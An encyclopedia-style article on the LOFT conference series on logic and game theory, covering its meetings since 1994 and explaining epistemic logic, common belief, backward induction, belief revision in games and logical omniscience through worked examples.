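# LOFT, the Conference on Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory

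## What LOFT is and how it has run since 1994

LOFT (Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory) is an academic conference held in a European city roughly every two years. The first meeting was in Marseille in January 1994, and the sixteenth was in London in June 2026. Logicians, economists, computer scientists and philosophers present papers on what rational people would do when the outcome also depends on other people's choices, and on what they would have to know or believe to do it. Bonanno and three co-editors wrote in their introduction to a set of papers from the tenth meeting that the central theme of the series is the application of logic, "in particular modal epistemic logic", to foundational questions about games and individual decisions. Modal epistemic logic has operators for "player i knows" or "player i believes".

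### Games, possible worlds and knowledge

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several people choose and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do in the game. Suppose Ann and Bob want to have lunch together, but each must set off separately for either the café or the park. Each gets 1 if they meet at either place and 0 if they miss each other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both going to the café is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the park. Ann cannot use the definition to choose between them, so she has to consider what Bob will do, which depends on what he expects her to do. Epistemic game theory models such expectations explicitly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*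 (2015) is a general survey of the field.

Logicians represent what a player knows by means of possible worlds, the different ways things might be. Say that the café is the usual place, that Ann has seen a notice on its door saying it is shut today, and that she has sent Bob a message about it. He has not replied. Three worlds are enough to describe the situation:

- In world *u* the café is open and Ann has sent nothing.
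- In world *v* the café is shut and Bob has not yet read Ann's message.
- In world *w* the café is shut and Bob has read it.

Let *w* be the actual world. Ann can rule out *u* because she saw the notice, but she cannot tell *v* from *w*. Bob can tell that he is in *w*. If he had not looked at his phone, he would be unable to tell *v* from *u*. Under the standard rule, player *i* knows a statement at a given world exactly when the statement is true at every world that *i* cannot tell apart from that one. Bonanno and Dégremont set out this rule formally in *Logic and Game Theory*, where *K*ᵢ before a statement means that *i* knows it.

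Let *p* stand for "the café is shut". At *w*, Ann and Bob both know *p*, but Ann doesn't know that Bob knows *p*. For all she can tell, the world is *v*, where Bob has not ruled out *u*, in which the café is open. Ann therefore still has a reason to hesitate before walking to the park, because if Bob has not read the message, he will presumably go to the café. Common knowledge is a much stronger condition, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

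Using this simple rule means making some strong assumptions about players. If Ann knows something, it is true, and she knows that she knows it. She also knows every logical consequence of what she knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. When she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it, which logicians call negative introspection. The system with all these properties is called S5.

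### Why game theorists and logicians met

Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, their foreword to the first collection of papers in the series, thought the meeting of the two subjects "no doubt inevitable". Many game theorists had come to questions about knowledge by trying to justify Nash equilibrium as the solution of a game, or to tighten it, which required them to spell out how the players were supposed to reason. Reinhard Selten's stricter version, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium in every later part of the game. Theorists who analysed it found unsuspected obstacles to backward induction, the method of solving a game by reasoning from its last move to its first. Others weakened Nash equilibrium to criteria of "rationalizability" that rest on the players' beliefs about each other's rationality.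 John Harsanyi had already shown in 1967–68 that a proper account of games in which players are unsure of one another's preferences needs an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs.

The two groups had also been using much the same mathematics. Robert Aumann's 1976 definition of knowledge divides the possible states of the world into cells. A player knows that an event has happened if the event includes every state in the player's cell. In the lunch example, Ann's cells are {*u*} and {*v*, *w*}, and Bob's are {*u*, *v*} and {*w*}. Bacharach and Mongin report that by 1994 it was a sort of folk theorem that the formulas provable in S5 are exactly those that hold in every model of this kind. Economists had in effect been doing modal logic in a different notation, and the foreword compares them to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who learns that he has been speaking prose all his life.

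The translation was useful because it exposed assumptions. Negative introspection is easy to miss in a partition of a set, but it looks doubtful when written out as an axiom, and two of the five papers in the 1994 collection challenge it. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed a weaker condition. Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson considered the "knowledge" of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and proved that if this knowledge includes a formal theory of arithmetic, it cannot satisfy the axiom. In another of the papers, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker worked out what two players would have to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. Each must know what the other believes they will do, and that the other maximises expected utility. This requires much more than rationality. Ann would have to know where Bob expects her to go, and she doesn't,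 because he hasn't answered her message.

Michael Bacharach, an economist at Oxford, also had a more general argument for logic, which Bonanno and Dégremont quote. He thought the puzzles of game theory were "neither empirical nor mathematical". In his view, people disagree about what "rational" and "solution" mean, and about whether certain arguments are sound, such as the argument that rational players must defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Logicians study reasoning, knowledge and counterfactuals, and it is their job to judge whether a disputed argument is valid. This seems right about validity but is less convincing about the meanings of the words, since one can define "rational" exactly in a formal language and still have the wrong definition.

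Bacharach and Mongin conceded that the correspondence between the two notations held, for the time being, only for the qualitative side of probability, such as what a player regards as certain, while most of game theory uses numerical probabilities. The programme of the 1998 LOFT meeting included work on this problem by Mongin and Aviad Heifetz, who were developing a probability logic for games. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, describe the logic that Heifetz and Mongin published in 2001 as particularly influential. It has an operator expressing that a player assigns a proposition at least a given probability.

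### Founders and organisers

LOFT's 1994 meeting, titled "Epistemic Logic and the Theory of Games and Decisions", was held at the Centre International de Rencontres Mathématiques in Marseille. Bacharach and Mongin edited the special issue of the journal *Theory and Decision* that came out the same year. With Louis-André Gérard-Varet and Hyun Song Shin, they then edited the conference book, *Epistemic Logic and the Theory of Games and Decisions* (Bacharach, Gérard-Varet and colleagues, 1997), which has fifteen chapters in three parts, on iterated and common knowledge, logical omniscience, and applications. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics obituary, AMSE's *Philippe Mongin, 1950-2020* (2020), mentions the Marseille conference and credits Mongin as one of the book's editors. Since this evidence shows who edited the papers but not who convened the meeting, it is safer to call the four LOFT's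 "first editors" than its founders. Mongin was especially well suited to the work, with degrees in philosophy, economics and mathematics.

Giacomo Bonanno, an economist at the University of California, Davis, and Wiebe van der Hoek, a logician and computer scientist, kept the series going. Both gave talks at the second meeting, in Turin in 1996, when van der Hoek was at Utrecht. By the fourth, in 2000, they were running the conference with Enrico Colombatto of the International Center for Economic Research (ICER), which hosted all four Turin meetings. LOFT's *Fourth Conference on Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory* (2000) lists the three as organisers, as does the programme for 2002. Van der Hoek later moved to Liverpool, where the conference met in 2006 with him, Bonanno and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as general chairs. Bonanno and van der Hoek then edited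 the journal issues from every meeting between 2010 and 2018, usually with a colleague from the host city. Thomas Ågotnes joined them for Bergen, Andrés Perea for Maastricht and Pierpaolo Battigalli for Milan.

By 2026 the leadership had changed. According to the call on the Logic List, the steering committee chairs were Perea (Maastricht University), Olivier Roy (University of Bayreuth) and Sonja Smets (University of Amsterdam). Mehmet Mars Seven (King's College London) was the local organiser. Neither Bonanno nor van der Hoek sat on the programme committee.

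### The sixteen meetings

The table rests mainly on the list of programmes and publications that LOFT keeps on Bonanno's university pages, with additions from library records.

| Meeting | Year | City | Resulting publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT1 | 1994 | Marseille | *Theory and Decision* 37 (1994); book, Kluwer (1997) |
| LOFT2 | 1996 | Turin | *Mathematical Social Sciences* 36 and 38 (from 1998) |
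| LOFT3 | 1998 | Turin | None listed |
| LOFT4 | 2000 | Turin | *Bulletin of Economic Research* 53 (2001) and 54 (2002) |
| LOFT5 | 2002 | Turin | Conference volume, ICER (2002); *Research in Economics* 57 (2003) |
| LOFT6 | 2004 | Leipzig | *Knowledge, Rationality and Action* / *Synthese* 147 (2005); book, Springer (2006) |
| LOFT7 | 2006 | Liverpool | Proceedings, University of Liverpool (2006); book, Amsterdam University Press (2008) |
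| LOFT8 | 2008 | Amsterdam | Book, Springer |
| LOFT9 | 2010 | Toulouse | *Journal of Applied Non-Classical Logics* 21 (2011); *International Journal of Game Theory* 42 (2013) |
| LOFT10 | 2012 | Seville | *Journal of Philosophical Logic* 42 (2013); *International Game Theory Review* 16 (2014) |
| LOFT11 | 2014 | Bergen | *Journal of Logic and Computation* 29 (2019) |
| LOFT12 | 2016 | Maastricht | *Studia Logica* 107 (2019) |
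| LOFT13 | 2018 | Milan | *Games and Economic Behavior* 123 (2020) |
| LOFT14 | 2022 | Groningen | None listed |
| LOFT15 | 2024 | Bayreuth | None listed |
| LOFT16 | 2026 | London | None listed |

The organisers call the conference "bi-annual", meaning every two years, and they have kept to that fairly well. Almost three years passed between Marseille and the first Turin meeting, just before Christmas 1996, and only eighteen months between the last December meeting and the first summer one, in 2000. The only real break came with the pandemic, when LOFT held no meeting in 2020, leaving four years between Milan and Groningen.

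The organisers' list is blank for LOFT3, but at least one of that meeting's papers, on belief and backward induction, appeared in the proceedings of another conference. The list also omits *Logic and the foundations of game and decision theory (LOFT 7)* (Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008), a book drawn from the Liverpool meeting. The last three entries may be blank partly because publications are still to come. The papers from Bergen took five years to appear, although four years had already passed since Groningen when the conference met in London.

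The editors produced two journal issues from each of the Toulouse and Seville meetings, one in a logic journal and one in a game theory journal. Bonanno and co-editors deliberately divided the Seville papers this way, sending the more logical ones to the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*. The arrangement is practical, since logicians and economists read different journals and get credit for publishing in different journals, but it restores some of the separation that the conference is meant to overcome.

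### How a meeting works

For the London conference, LOFT asked authors for an extended abstract of about five to at most ten pages, not counting references and appendices. It had set the same ten-page limit for Bayreuth in 2024. Abstracts had to be prepared for double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The deadline was 15 February 2026, which the organisers later moved by a week, with decisions to follow in early April. Authors could not submit papers that had already appeared in print or were likely to do so before the conference, so the work presented at LOFT is mostly not yet published. The organisers expected to publish a selection of the papers in one or two special issues after the conference.

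The meeting ran from 24 to 26 June at King's College London. Attendance with dinner cost £150, or £50 for students (King's College London, *Conference on Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory*, 2026). The four invited speakers were the computer scientists Michal Feldman of Tel Aviv University and Maria Polukarov of King's, the philosopher Remco Heesen of the London School of Economics, and the economist Debraj Ray of New York University. The programme committee announced in Seven's *Call for Papers* (2026) had members from universities in Europe, the United States, China, India and Australia.

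LOFT is a small conference by the standards of computer science. At the 1996 conference in Turin, most speakers had forty minutes, with ten minutes between talks and a free afternoon on the third day. In 2000 the organisers reserved the last five minutes of each talk for discussion.

### Subjects and neighbours

The 1996 sessions stayed close to the concerns of the Marseille book. LOFT's programme for that meeting, *Logic and the Foundations of the Theory of Games and Decisions* (1996), lists sessions on inductive reasoning and belief revision, game-theoretical issues, epistemic logic and its applications, and beliefs and decisions. Three talks on the first afternoon dealt solely with backward induction. But the programme already included a paper by Daniel Osherson and Eric Martin on belief revision in scientific discovery.

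The range of topics then grew. The 1998 meeting had a session on multi-agent systems, and in 2000 Dov Samet spoke on how players learn to play a game. The fifth conference, in 2002, opened with Oliver Board's talk on modelling deception, followed by Yaniv Hanoch's on the place of emotions in bounded rationality, the study of reasoners with limited time and ability. By the 2010 meeting in Toulouse, the papers also covered social choice, the theory of how a group forms a collective decision from its members' opinions. Frederik Herzberg and Daniel Eckert presented impossibility results for infinite electorates. Other speakers there discussed negotiation, strategies simple enough for a limited player, and unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all.

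LOFT's stated aims have hardly changed. In the abstract booklet for Amsterdam, LOFT (2008), the organisers gave preference to papers that bring together several fields, among them game and decision theory, logic, "computer science and artificial intelligence", philosophy, cognitive psychology and mathematics. They used almost the same sentence for London in 2026. The topics they asked for that year were modal logics for games and protocols, the foundations of game and decision theory, models of learning and information processing, and bounded rationality. The mention of artificial intelligence therefore predates the recent excitement about it. AI safety is not among the fields or the topics.

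LOFT nonetheless shares some topics with agent foundations, in which AI alignment researchers use mathematics to study how idealised agents reason and make decisions. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. The shared topics are mainly reasoners who cannot work everything out and programs that can read each other's code.

The conference series closest to LOFT in subject is TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), and many people have taken part in both. TARK's 2015 programme committee included Roy, Wooldridge and Burkhard Schipper, an economist at Davis who spoke at LOFT in 2010 and served on its committee in 2026. Ågotnes and van der Hoek both had papers on the 2015 TARK programme about how groups pool and pass on what their members know.

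## How players reason about each other, and what they do when surprised

The papers from the first LOFT meeting examined how many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge players need before they can predict one another. For example, Ann cannot decide where to have lunch if she does not know whether Bob has read her message. By the ninth meeting, in 2010, Bonanno was working on what happens to a prediction after a player makes an unexpected move.

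### Common knowledge and common belief

Suppose the world can be in one of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, but he recognises 4. Let the true state be 1, and take the event {1, 2, 3}, meaning that the state is not 4. Ann considers only 1 and 2 possible, and Bob considers only 1, 2 and 3 possible. All of these states belong to the event, so both Ann and Bob know the event.

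At state 3, however, Ann would not know it, because she would consider state 4 possible. Bob cannot rule out state 3, so he doesn't know that Ann knows, although Ann does know that Bob knows. Common knowledge requires every level of knowledge about knowledge, so it fails here at the second level.

Aumann's 1976 paper gives a test for common knowledge that avoids checking infinitely many levels. A state is reachable if a chain of states connects it to the true state, with each step linking two states that some player cannot tell apart. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every reachable state. At state 1, the event is not common knowledge, because Bob cannot tell 1 from 3, and Ann cannot tell 3 from 4, which is outside the event. Since all four states are connected, Ann and Bob have common knowledge only that the state is one of the four.

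Common belief has the same structure, except that beliefs may be false. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, one of the papers in the first LOFT collection, surveyed and extended the ways of axiomatising it. The difficulty is that a formula has to be finite, while the definition is an infinite list. Write *E*φ for "everyone believes φ" and *C*φ for "φ is common belief". Two principles replace the list:

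- The fixed-point axiom is *C*φ → *E*(φ ∧ *C*φ). If φ is common belief, everyone believes φ and also believes that φ is common belief.
- The induction rule allows one to pass from a proof of φ → *E*φ to *E*φ → *C*φ. If φ cannot be true without everyone believing it, then it is common belief as soon as everyone believes it.

The levels follow from the axiom one at a time. Everyone believes *C*φ, and *C*φ implies that everyone believes φ, so everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on for each higher level. The induction rule applies most naturally to a public event, such as an auctioneer calling out a price to the whole room.

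Axioms of this kind are adequate if they prove every formula that holds in all the models, and no others. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, and independently Lismont, had shown that such axioms are adequate for possible-worlds models. Lismont and Mongin wanted to assume less about individual believers, so they used "neighbourhood" models, which list the propositions that each player accepts at each world. They needed only monotonicity, which means that if φ implies χ, anyone who believes φ also believes χ. Their players can believe φ and believe χ without believing "φ and χ", and they need not believe every theorem. Monotonicity is still a form of logical omniscience, but a much milder one than in S5.

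Lismont found that in these weaker models the axioms can fail if one defines common belief as the infinite list of all its finite levels, so the circular fixed-point property is stronger than the list. The logic is still decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine in finitely many steps whether a formula is a theorem.

### From common belief to a prediction

Game theorists care about common belief mainly because they can apply it to rationality. In the following game, Ann chooses a row and Bob simultaneously chooses a column. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

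| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

Centre gives Bob more than Right whatever Ann does (2 against 1 if she plays Up, 1 against 0 if she plays Down), so game theorists say that Centre strictly dominates Right. If Bob is rational, he won't play Right. Down is better for Ann than Up only if Bob plays Right. If she is rational and believes that Bob is too, she plays Up, which gives her more against either of his other choices (3 against 1 and 2 against 1). If Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is, he expects Up and plays Centre, which gives him 2 rather than 1.

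Each deletion uses one more level of belief about rationality. In a larger game the process may take many rounds, and common belief in rationality covers them all. This is the idea behind rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984. In a two-player game, if one also deletes any strategy that a random mixture of others strictly dominates, the surviving strategies are those that rational players can choose when their rationality is common belief. Unlike Stalnaker's conditions for Nash equilibrium, this does not require each player to know what the other expects them to do. But the procedure often predicts little, and in the lunch game it deletes nothing.

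Stalnaker proposed a stricter procedure, strong rationalizability, in 1994, and Bonanno gave a version without mixed strategies in the book from LOFT7. Both procedures delete strategy profiles, which are combinations of one strategy for each player, instead of deleting whole strategies as the usual method does. Bonanno's version deletes a profile if some player has an alternative strategy that does strictly better against the opponent's strategy in that profile, and at least as well in every other remaining profile that contains the player's original strategy. The reasoning assumes that players have correct beliefs, meaning that they don't rule out what is actually happening. If Ann considers the true profile possible, and another strategy would serve her better there and no worse in any other profile she considers possible, her choice is not rational.

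Trost, in *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles*, a paper given at LOFT9, used this game to separate the two versions:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |

Bonanno's procedure first removes Up–Left and Down–Left, because Bob does better with Centre than with Left against Up and Down, and equally well against Middle. It then removes Down–Centre and Down–Right, where Ann would do better with Middle, and then Up–Centre, where Bob would do better with Right. This leaves Up–Right and all three profiles containing Middle, so Up and Left each appear in a surviving profile even though Up–Left was removed.

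Stalnaker's procedure leaves only Up–Right. If Ann plays Up 60% of the time and Down 40%, she averages at least 2.2 against every column, while Middle gives her 2. Trost traced the disagreement to what the players believe about each other's attitude to risk. If the numbers are money, someone who maximises expected money never plays Middle, but a cautious person may well prefer a certain 2. Stalnaker's result follows from common belief that everyone maximises expected payoff, and Bonanno's from common belief that everyone maximises expected utility, where more money is always better but need not be proportionally better. Both results also assume that at least one player has correct beliefs, and that there is common belief that all players have correct beliefs and are aware of their own choices. Assuming that players are aware of their own choices is mild, but assuming correct beliefs is strong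 when the players may never have met.

### Surprise and backward induction

When players move in turn, they can learn during the game that they were wrong about each other. In one such game, Ann first chooses whether to end the game or pass. If she passes, Bob has the same choice, and if he passes too, Ann makes a final choice.

| Course of play | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1 | 0 |
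| Ann passes, Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both pass, Ann stops | 3 | 1 |
| Both pass, Ann passes again | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction starts at the last move, where Ann would stop because stopping gives her 3 and continuing gives her 2. Bob foresees this, so he would stop before her to get 2 rather than 1. Ann foresees that, so she stops at her first move.

Suppose Ann passes anyway. Bob's reason for stopping was that Ann would act rationally at the last move, but by the same argument a rational Ann would never have let him move. If he decides that she is erratic, and thinks the chance that she will pass again is above one in three, he does better by passing. If Ann can foresee that, she has a good reason to pass at the start, so her passing is not evidence that she is erratic.

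In *Backward induction in games*, Rabinowicz (2000) names Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Pettit among the critics of backward induction. Their criticism, which began in the late 1980s, is that the method assumes rational play at points in the game that, by the method's own reasoning, rational players never reach.

Asheim (1999) pointed out that two well-known papers, both published outside the LOFT collections, seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome, while Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that common certainty of rationality at the start of the game does not. The theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Aumann's players have knowledge, which cannot turn out to be false, and they are rational at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Ben-Porath's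 players are certain of each other's rationality only until something contradicts it. In the game above, Bob can begin certain that Ann is rational and will stop, then abandon that belief when she passes. Ben-Porath's assumption seems more realistic, since actual players can be surprised.

In *Belief revision in games*, from the LOFT2 special issue, Stalnaker (1998) drew the general lesson that whether a choice is rational depends on what players believe and on their policies for revising those beliefs after surprising information. The dispute then becomes which policies are reasonable. In *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, Clausing (2004) showed that true common belief in rationality before play does not yield backward induction, but a "forward belief" condition on the players' revised beliefs does.

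Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, proposed that players respond to an unexpected move by changing their beliefs about their opponents' preferences as little as possible, while still believing that the opponents are choosing optimally. Bob might conclude that Ann values stopping immediately less than he had thought. But he has no reason to change his mind about her preferences at the last move. He still expects her to stop there, so he stops first.

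Forward induction is a different policy, under which Bob looks for a sensible plan behind the surprising move. Perea (2010) compared it with backward induction, represented as common belief in *future* rationality, whatever has happened so far. Here forward induction also leads Bob to stop, because the best explanation of Ann's pass is that she hopes he will pass too and plans to stop after that. But Bob would make no logical mistake if he dismissed her as erratic instead. That policy is compatible with rationality in the sense of choosing the best action given one's beliefs.

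### Bonanno's plausibility order

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a general theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. One can picture its method as a ranking of possibilities from most to least plausible. A person who learns something unexpected discards the possibilities it rules out and believes the most plausible of the rest. Bonanno (2010) applied the theory to games in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, first presented at LOFT9.

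The items to rank are histories, the sequences of moves made so far. A player who has to move without having seen every earlier move may be unable to tell several histories apart, and these form an information set. To describe players' beliefs, David Kreps and Robert Wilson had introduced the "assessment", which consists of a strategy for each player and, at each information set, probabilities for the histories in it. This definition doesn't specify how the strategies and the probabilities should be related after a surprise.

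A plausibility order ranks all the histories of the game, with ties allowed. Adding a move to a history can never make it more plausible. At every history at least one available move leaves plausibility unchanged, and such a move does so throughout the information set. Chance moves always leave it unchanged. An assessment is AGM-consistent if some order of this kind satisfies two conditions:

- Players give positive probability to exactly those moves that preserve plausibility.
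- At each information set, the player gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in it.

The following game is adapted from one of Bonanno's examples, simplified and with payoffs added. Ann can opt out, go left or go right. If she opts out, she gets 2 and Bob gets 0. Otherwise, Bob learns that she stayed in but not which way she went, and he has to guess. If he guesses correctly, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if she went left, and both get 1 if she went right. If he guesses wrong, both get 0.

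Consider an assessment in which Ann opts out, while Bob would guess right if he had to move, because he would be sure that she had gone right. This order supports it, with the most plausible histories first:

1. The start of the game; Ann opts out.
2. Ann goes right; Ann goes right and Bob guesses right.
3. Ann goes left; Ann goes left and Bob guesses right.
4. The two histories in which Bob guesses left.

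Both conditions hold. Ann's strategy is to opt out, which is her only move that preserves plausibility. Bob's is to guess right, which preserves plausibility whether Ann went left or right. He believes she went right because that is the more plausible of the two histories he cannot tell apart. The choices are also sequentially rational, meaning that each is the best available given the player's beliefs at that point. Bob gets 1 by guessing right if Ann went right. Ann gets 2 by opting out, and would get 0 by going left or 1 by going right.

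Bonanno calls an assessment a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it is AGM-consistent and sequentially rational, and if its probabilities obey Bayes' rule throughout the game, including after surprises. Every such equilibrium is subgame-perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria are not perfect Bayesian. Suppose Ann can opt out, hand the move to Carol, or hand it to Bob, who chooses high or low before Carol moves. When Carol moves, she cannot tell whether Ann handed her the move directly, Bob chose high, or Bob chose low. She can accept or refuse, and accepting is better for her only if Bob chose low. In Bonanno's version of this game, one such equilibrium has Ann opt out, though Bob would choose high and Carol would accept if they had to move. Subgame perfection cannot exclude it because Carol's information set includes all three possibilities, so no later part of the game counts as a separate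 subgame.

AGM-consistency does exclude it. Everyone expects Bob to choose high, so "Ann hands over to Bob and he chooses high" is exactly as plausible as "Ann hands over to Bob". "Ann hands over to Bob and he chooses low" is less plausible, so Carol cannot believe it. Ann's surprising move gives Carol no reason to suppose that Bob also made one.

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium lies at the other end. They obtain beliefs after surprises by giving every move at least a small probability, calculating beliefs by Bayes' rule, and letting the probabilities of the unexpected moves shrink to zero. Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense. Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, so each has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of Bonanno's kind too.

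The converse fails here as well, because Kreps and Wilson's condition also requires plausibility to be measurable. It must be possible to assign numbers to histories so that a given move lowers plausibility by the same amount at every history in its information set. Bonanno gives an example with two unexpected moves, where comparing one pair of histories implies that the moves are equally surprising and comparing another pair implies that they are not. No such numbers can fit both comparisons, though a ranking can. The LOFT 2010 programme, *9th Conference on Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory* (2010), lists Bonanno's talk as a "characterization of sequential equilibrium". *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2014) later supplied the missing step, using a numerical property of the order to get from his equilibrium to Kreps and Wilson's.

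### Objections and recent work

The players all share a single plausibility order, so they agree about which surprises are more plausible than others. Bonanno (2011), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II*, derives the order from AGM principles for individual players' beliefs, but the derivation also requires a common prior, roughly the assumption that the players start from the same view of the game. This assumption is hardest to defend after a surprise, which is where the theory relies on it, because people who agree about what will happen can easily disagree about why it didn't.

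AGM-consistency also allows a player's beliefs about different opponents' choices to be correlated, whereas Kreps and Wilson's condition requires them to be independent. Bonanno left suitable independence conditions for later work. Other theorists handle surprise with conditional probability systems, which specify in advance the probability of every event given every other. Bonanno considers these more elaborate than a game needs, since players typically receive very few distinct pieces of information.

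The opt-out game shows a more serious limitation. Ann gets 2 by opting out, at most 1 by going right, and possibly 3 by going left. If Bob looks for a sensible reason why she stayed in, he should conclude that she went left and guess accordingly, in which case Ann should stay in. Under the order above he believes she went right, yet that order passes every test. AGM-consistency ensures that beliefs after a surprise are coherent, but not that they explain the surprise well. Sequential equilibrium has the same limitation, since it allows the same assessment.

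Bonanno included the theory in his textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), but other definitions remain in use. In his Bocconi University lecture *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025), Battigalli refers to "notions" of perfect Bayesian equilibrium and adopts the most general one that meets a minimal Bayesian requirement.

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) used Bonanno's definition in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* because it applies to games in general and an algorithm can check it more easily than Kreps and Wilson's condition. They adapted counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that solves a game by simulating it repeatedly and shifting each player towards actions that would have done better. After each round, their program builds a plausibility order from the current strategies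 and uses it to set the beliefs. It applies Bayes' rule at information sets that play would reach under those strategies. At other information sets, it divides the probability equally among the most plausible histories, a convenient choice that AGM-consistency permits but does not require.

Konicki and colleagues proved that the method converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their evidence for other two-player games is experimental. They ran the method on about 2,000 games derived from a card game, with payoffs of around 10. After 5,000 rounds, the most that a player could gain by changing a single choice averaged less than 0.01. The method usually took longer to run than the ordinary one, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

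Konicki and colleagues then used the equilibria to help build simplified models of games too large to write out in full, where the solution of the current model determines which strategies to add next. In a card game, perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly led to better models than Nash equilibrium did. In a bargaining game, neither had a clear advantage. They suggest that this is because players in much of the bargaining model already know exactly where they are in the game, so the theory of belief revision has little effect.

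## Players who cannot work everything out

The players in Bonanno's theory can be badly wrong about each other, but they never make a mistake in logic. Two rules of standard epistemic logic guarantee this:

- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is *K*ᵢφ. Player *i* therefore knows every theorem.
- Axiom K: (*K*ᵢφ ∧ *K*ᵢ(φ → ψ)) → *K*ᵢψ. If *i* knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then *i* knows ψ.

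Suppose Ann has learned the rules of chess. Under the rules every game eventually ends, so backward induction from the final positions would settle which opening moves are best. Let *R* state the rules, and let *M* be the true statement that names a best opening move. Since *M* follows from *R*, the formula *R* → *M* is a theorem, and by necessitation Ann knows it. She also knows *R*, so by axiom K she knows *M*. In reality, nobody has worked out the best opening, because there are far too many positions to examine.

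*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this problem of logical omniscience to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on epistemic logic, and describes the solution as a balance between idealisation and the reasoner's logical abilities. Deleting both rules would remove the omniscience but might leave players who draw no conclusions at all.

Fagin and Halpern had already proposed a logic of awareness by the time of the first LOFT meeting, whose book covers the problem. In their logic, an agent explicitly knows whatever it both implicitly knows and is aware of. This doesn't help much with chess, since Ann would know *M* as soon as she thought about it. The logic also allows an agent to explicitly know a conclusion without being aware of the premises it came from. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) introduces a variant for those who think that explicit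 conclusions should rest only on premises the agent is aware of.

### Inference as an act

Philippe Balbiani, David Fernández-Duque and Emiliano Lorini wanted a logic that also describes the steps by which an agent reaches a conclusion. Bonanno, van der Hoek and Perea (2019), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, include their work among the papers from LOFT12. In an earlier version, *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016), each agent has background knowledge, which corresponds to long-term memory, and explicit beliefs, which correspond to what the agent has in mind at the moment. The explicit beliefs are simply a list of propositions, as in Lismont and Mongin's neighbourhood models. Four mental acts change the list: perceiving something, forgetting it, joining two beliefs with "and", and inferring ψ from φ. An agent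 can make this inference only if it explicitly believes φ and has φ → ψ in its background knowledge.

Their example has two robot carers, A and B, and a patient who signals with a coloured light. Red means the patient needs help, and green means the patient is resting. A knows what both colours mean, but B knows only what red means. The patient switches on the red light.

1. Both robots perceive the light and believe that it is red. Neither yet believes that the patient needs help.
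2. Both infer that the patient needs help. Neither yet believes that the other believes it.
3. After two more inferences, one about each robot's beliefs, they have common belief that the patient needs help.

If the light is green, the same kind of inference leads A to believe that the patient is resting, but it has no effect on B.

The robots reach common belief so quickly partly because the logic treats every mental act as public and has all the agents perform it together. Balbiani and colleagues planned to relax this assumption by adding private mental acts. They also assumed that background knowledge never changes and obeys all the rules of S5, including the two above. They justified this by describing background knowledge as a store of information already closed under deduction.

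This last assumption reintroduces omniscience. Under another of their axioms, an agent who explicitly believes φ also explicitly believes ψ if its background knowledge implies that the two are equivalent. Any two statements Ann knows are equivalent in this sense, because both are true in every world she considers possible. If the rules of chess are in her background knowledge, so is the best opening. Once she explicitly believes that bishops move diagonally, she explicitly believes *M* as well, without performing any inference. The logic therefore suits an agent that, like the robots, takes time to apply known rules to new evidence, but not one that takes time to do mathematics.

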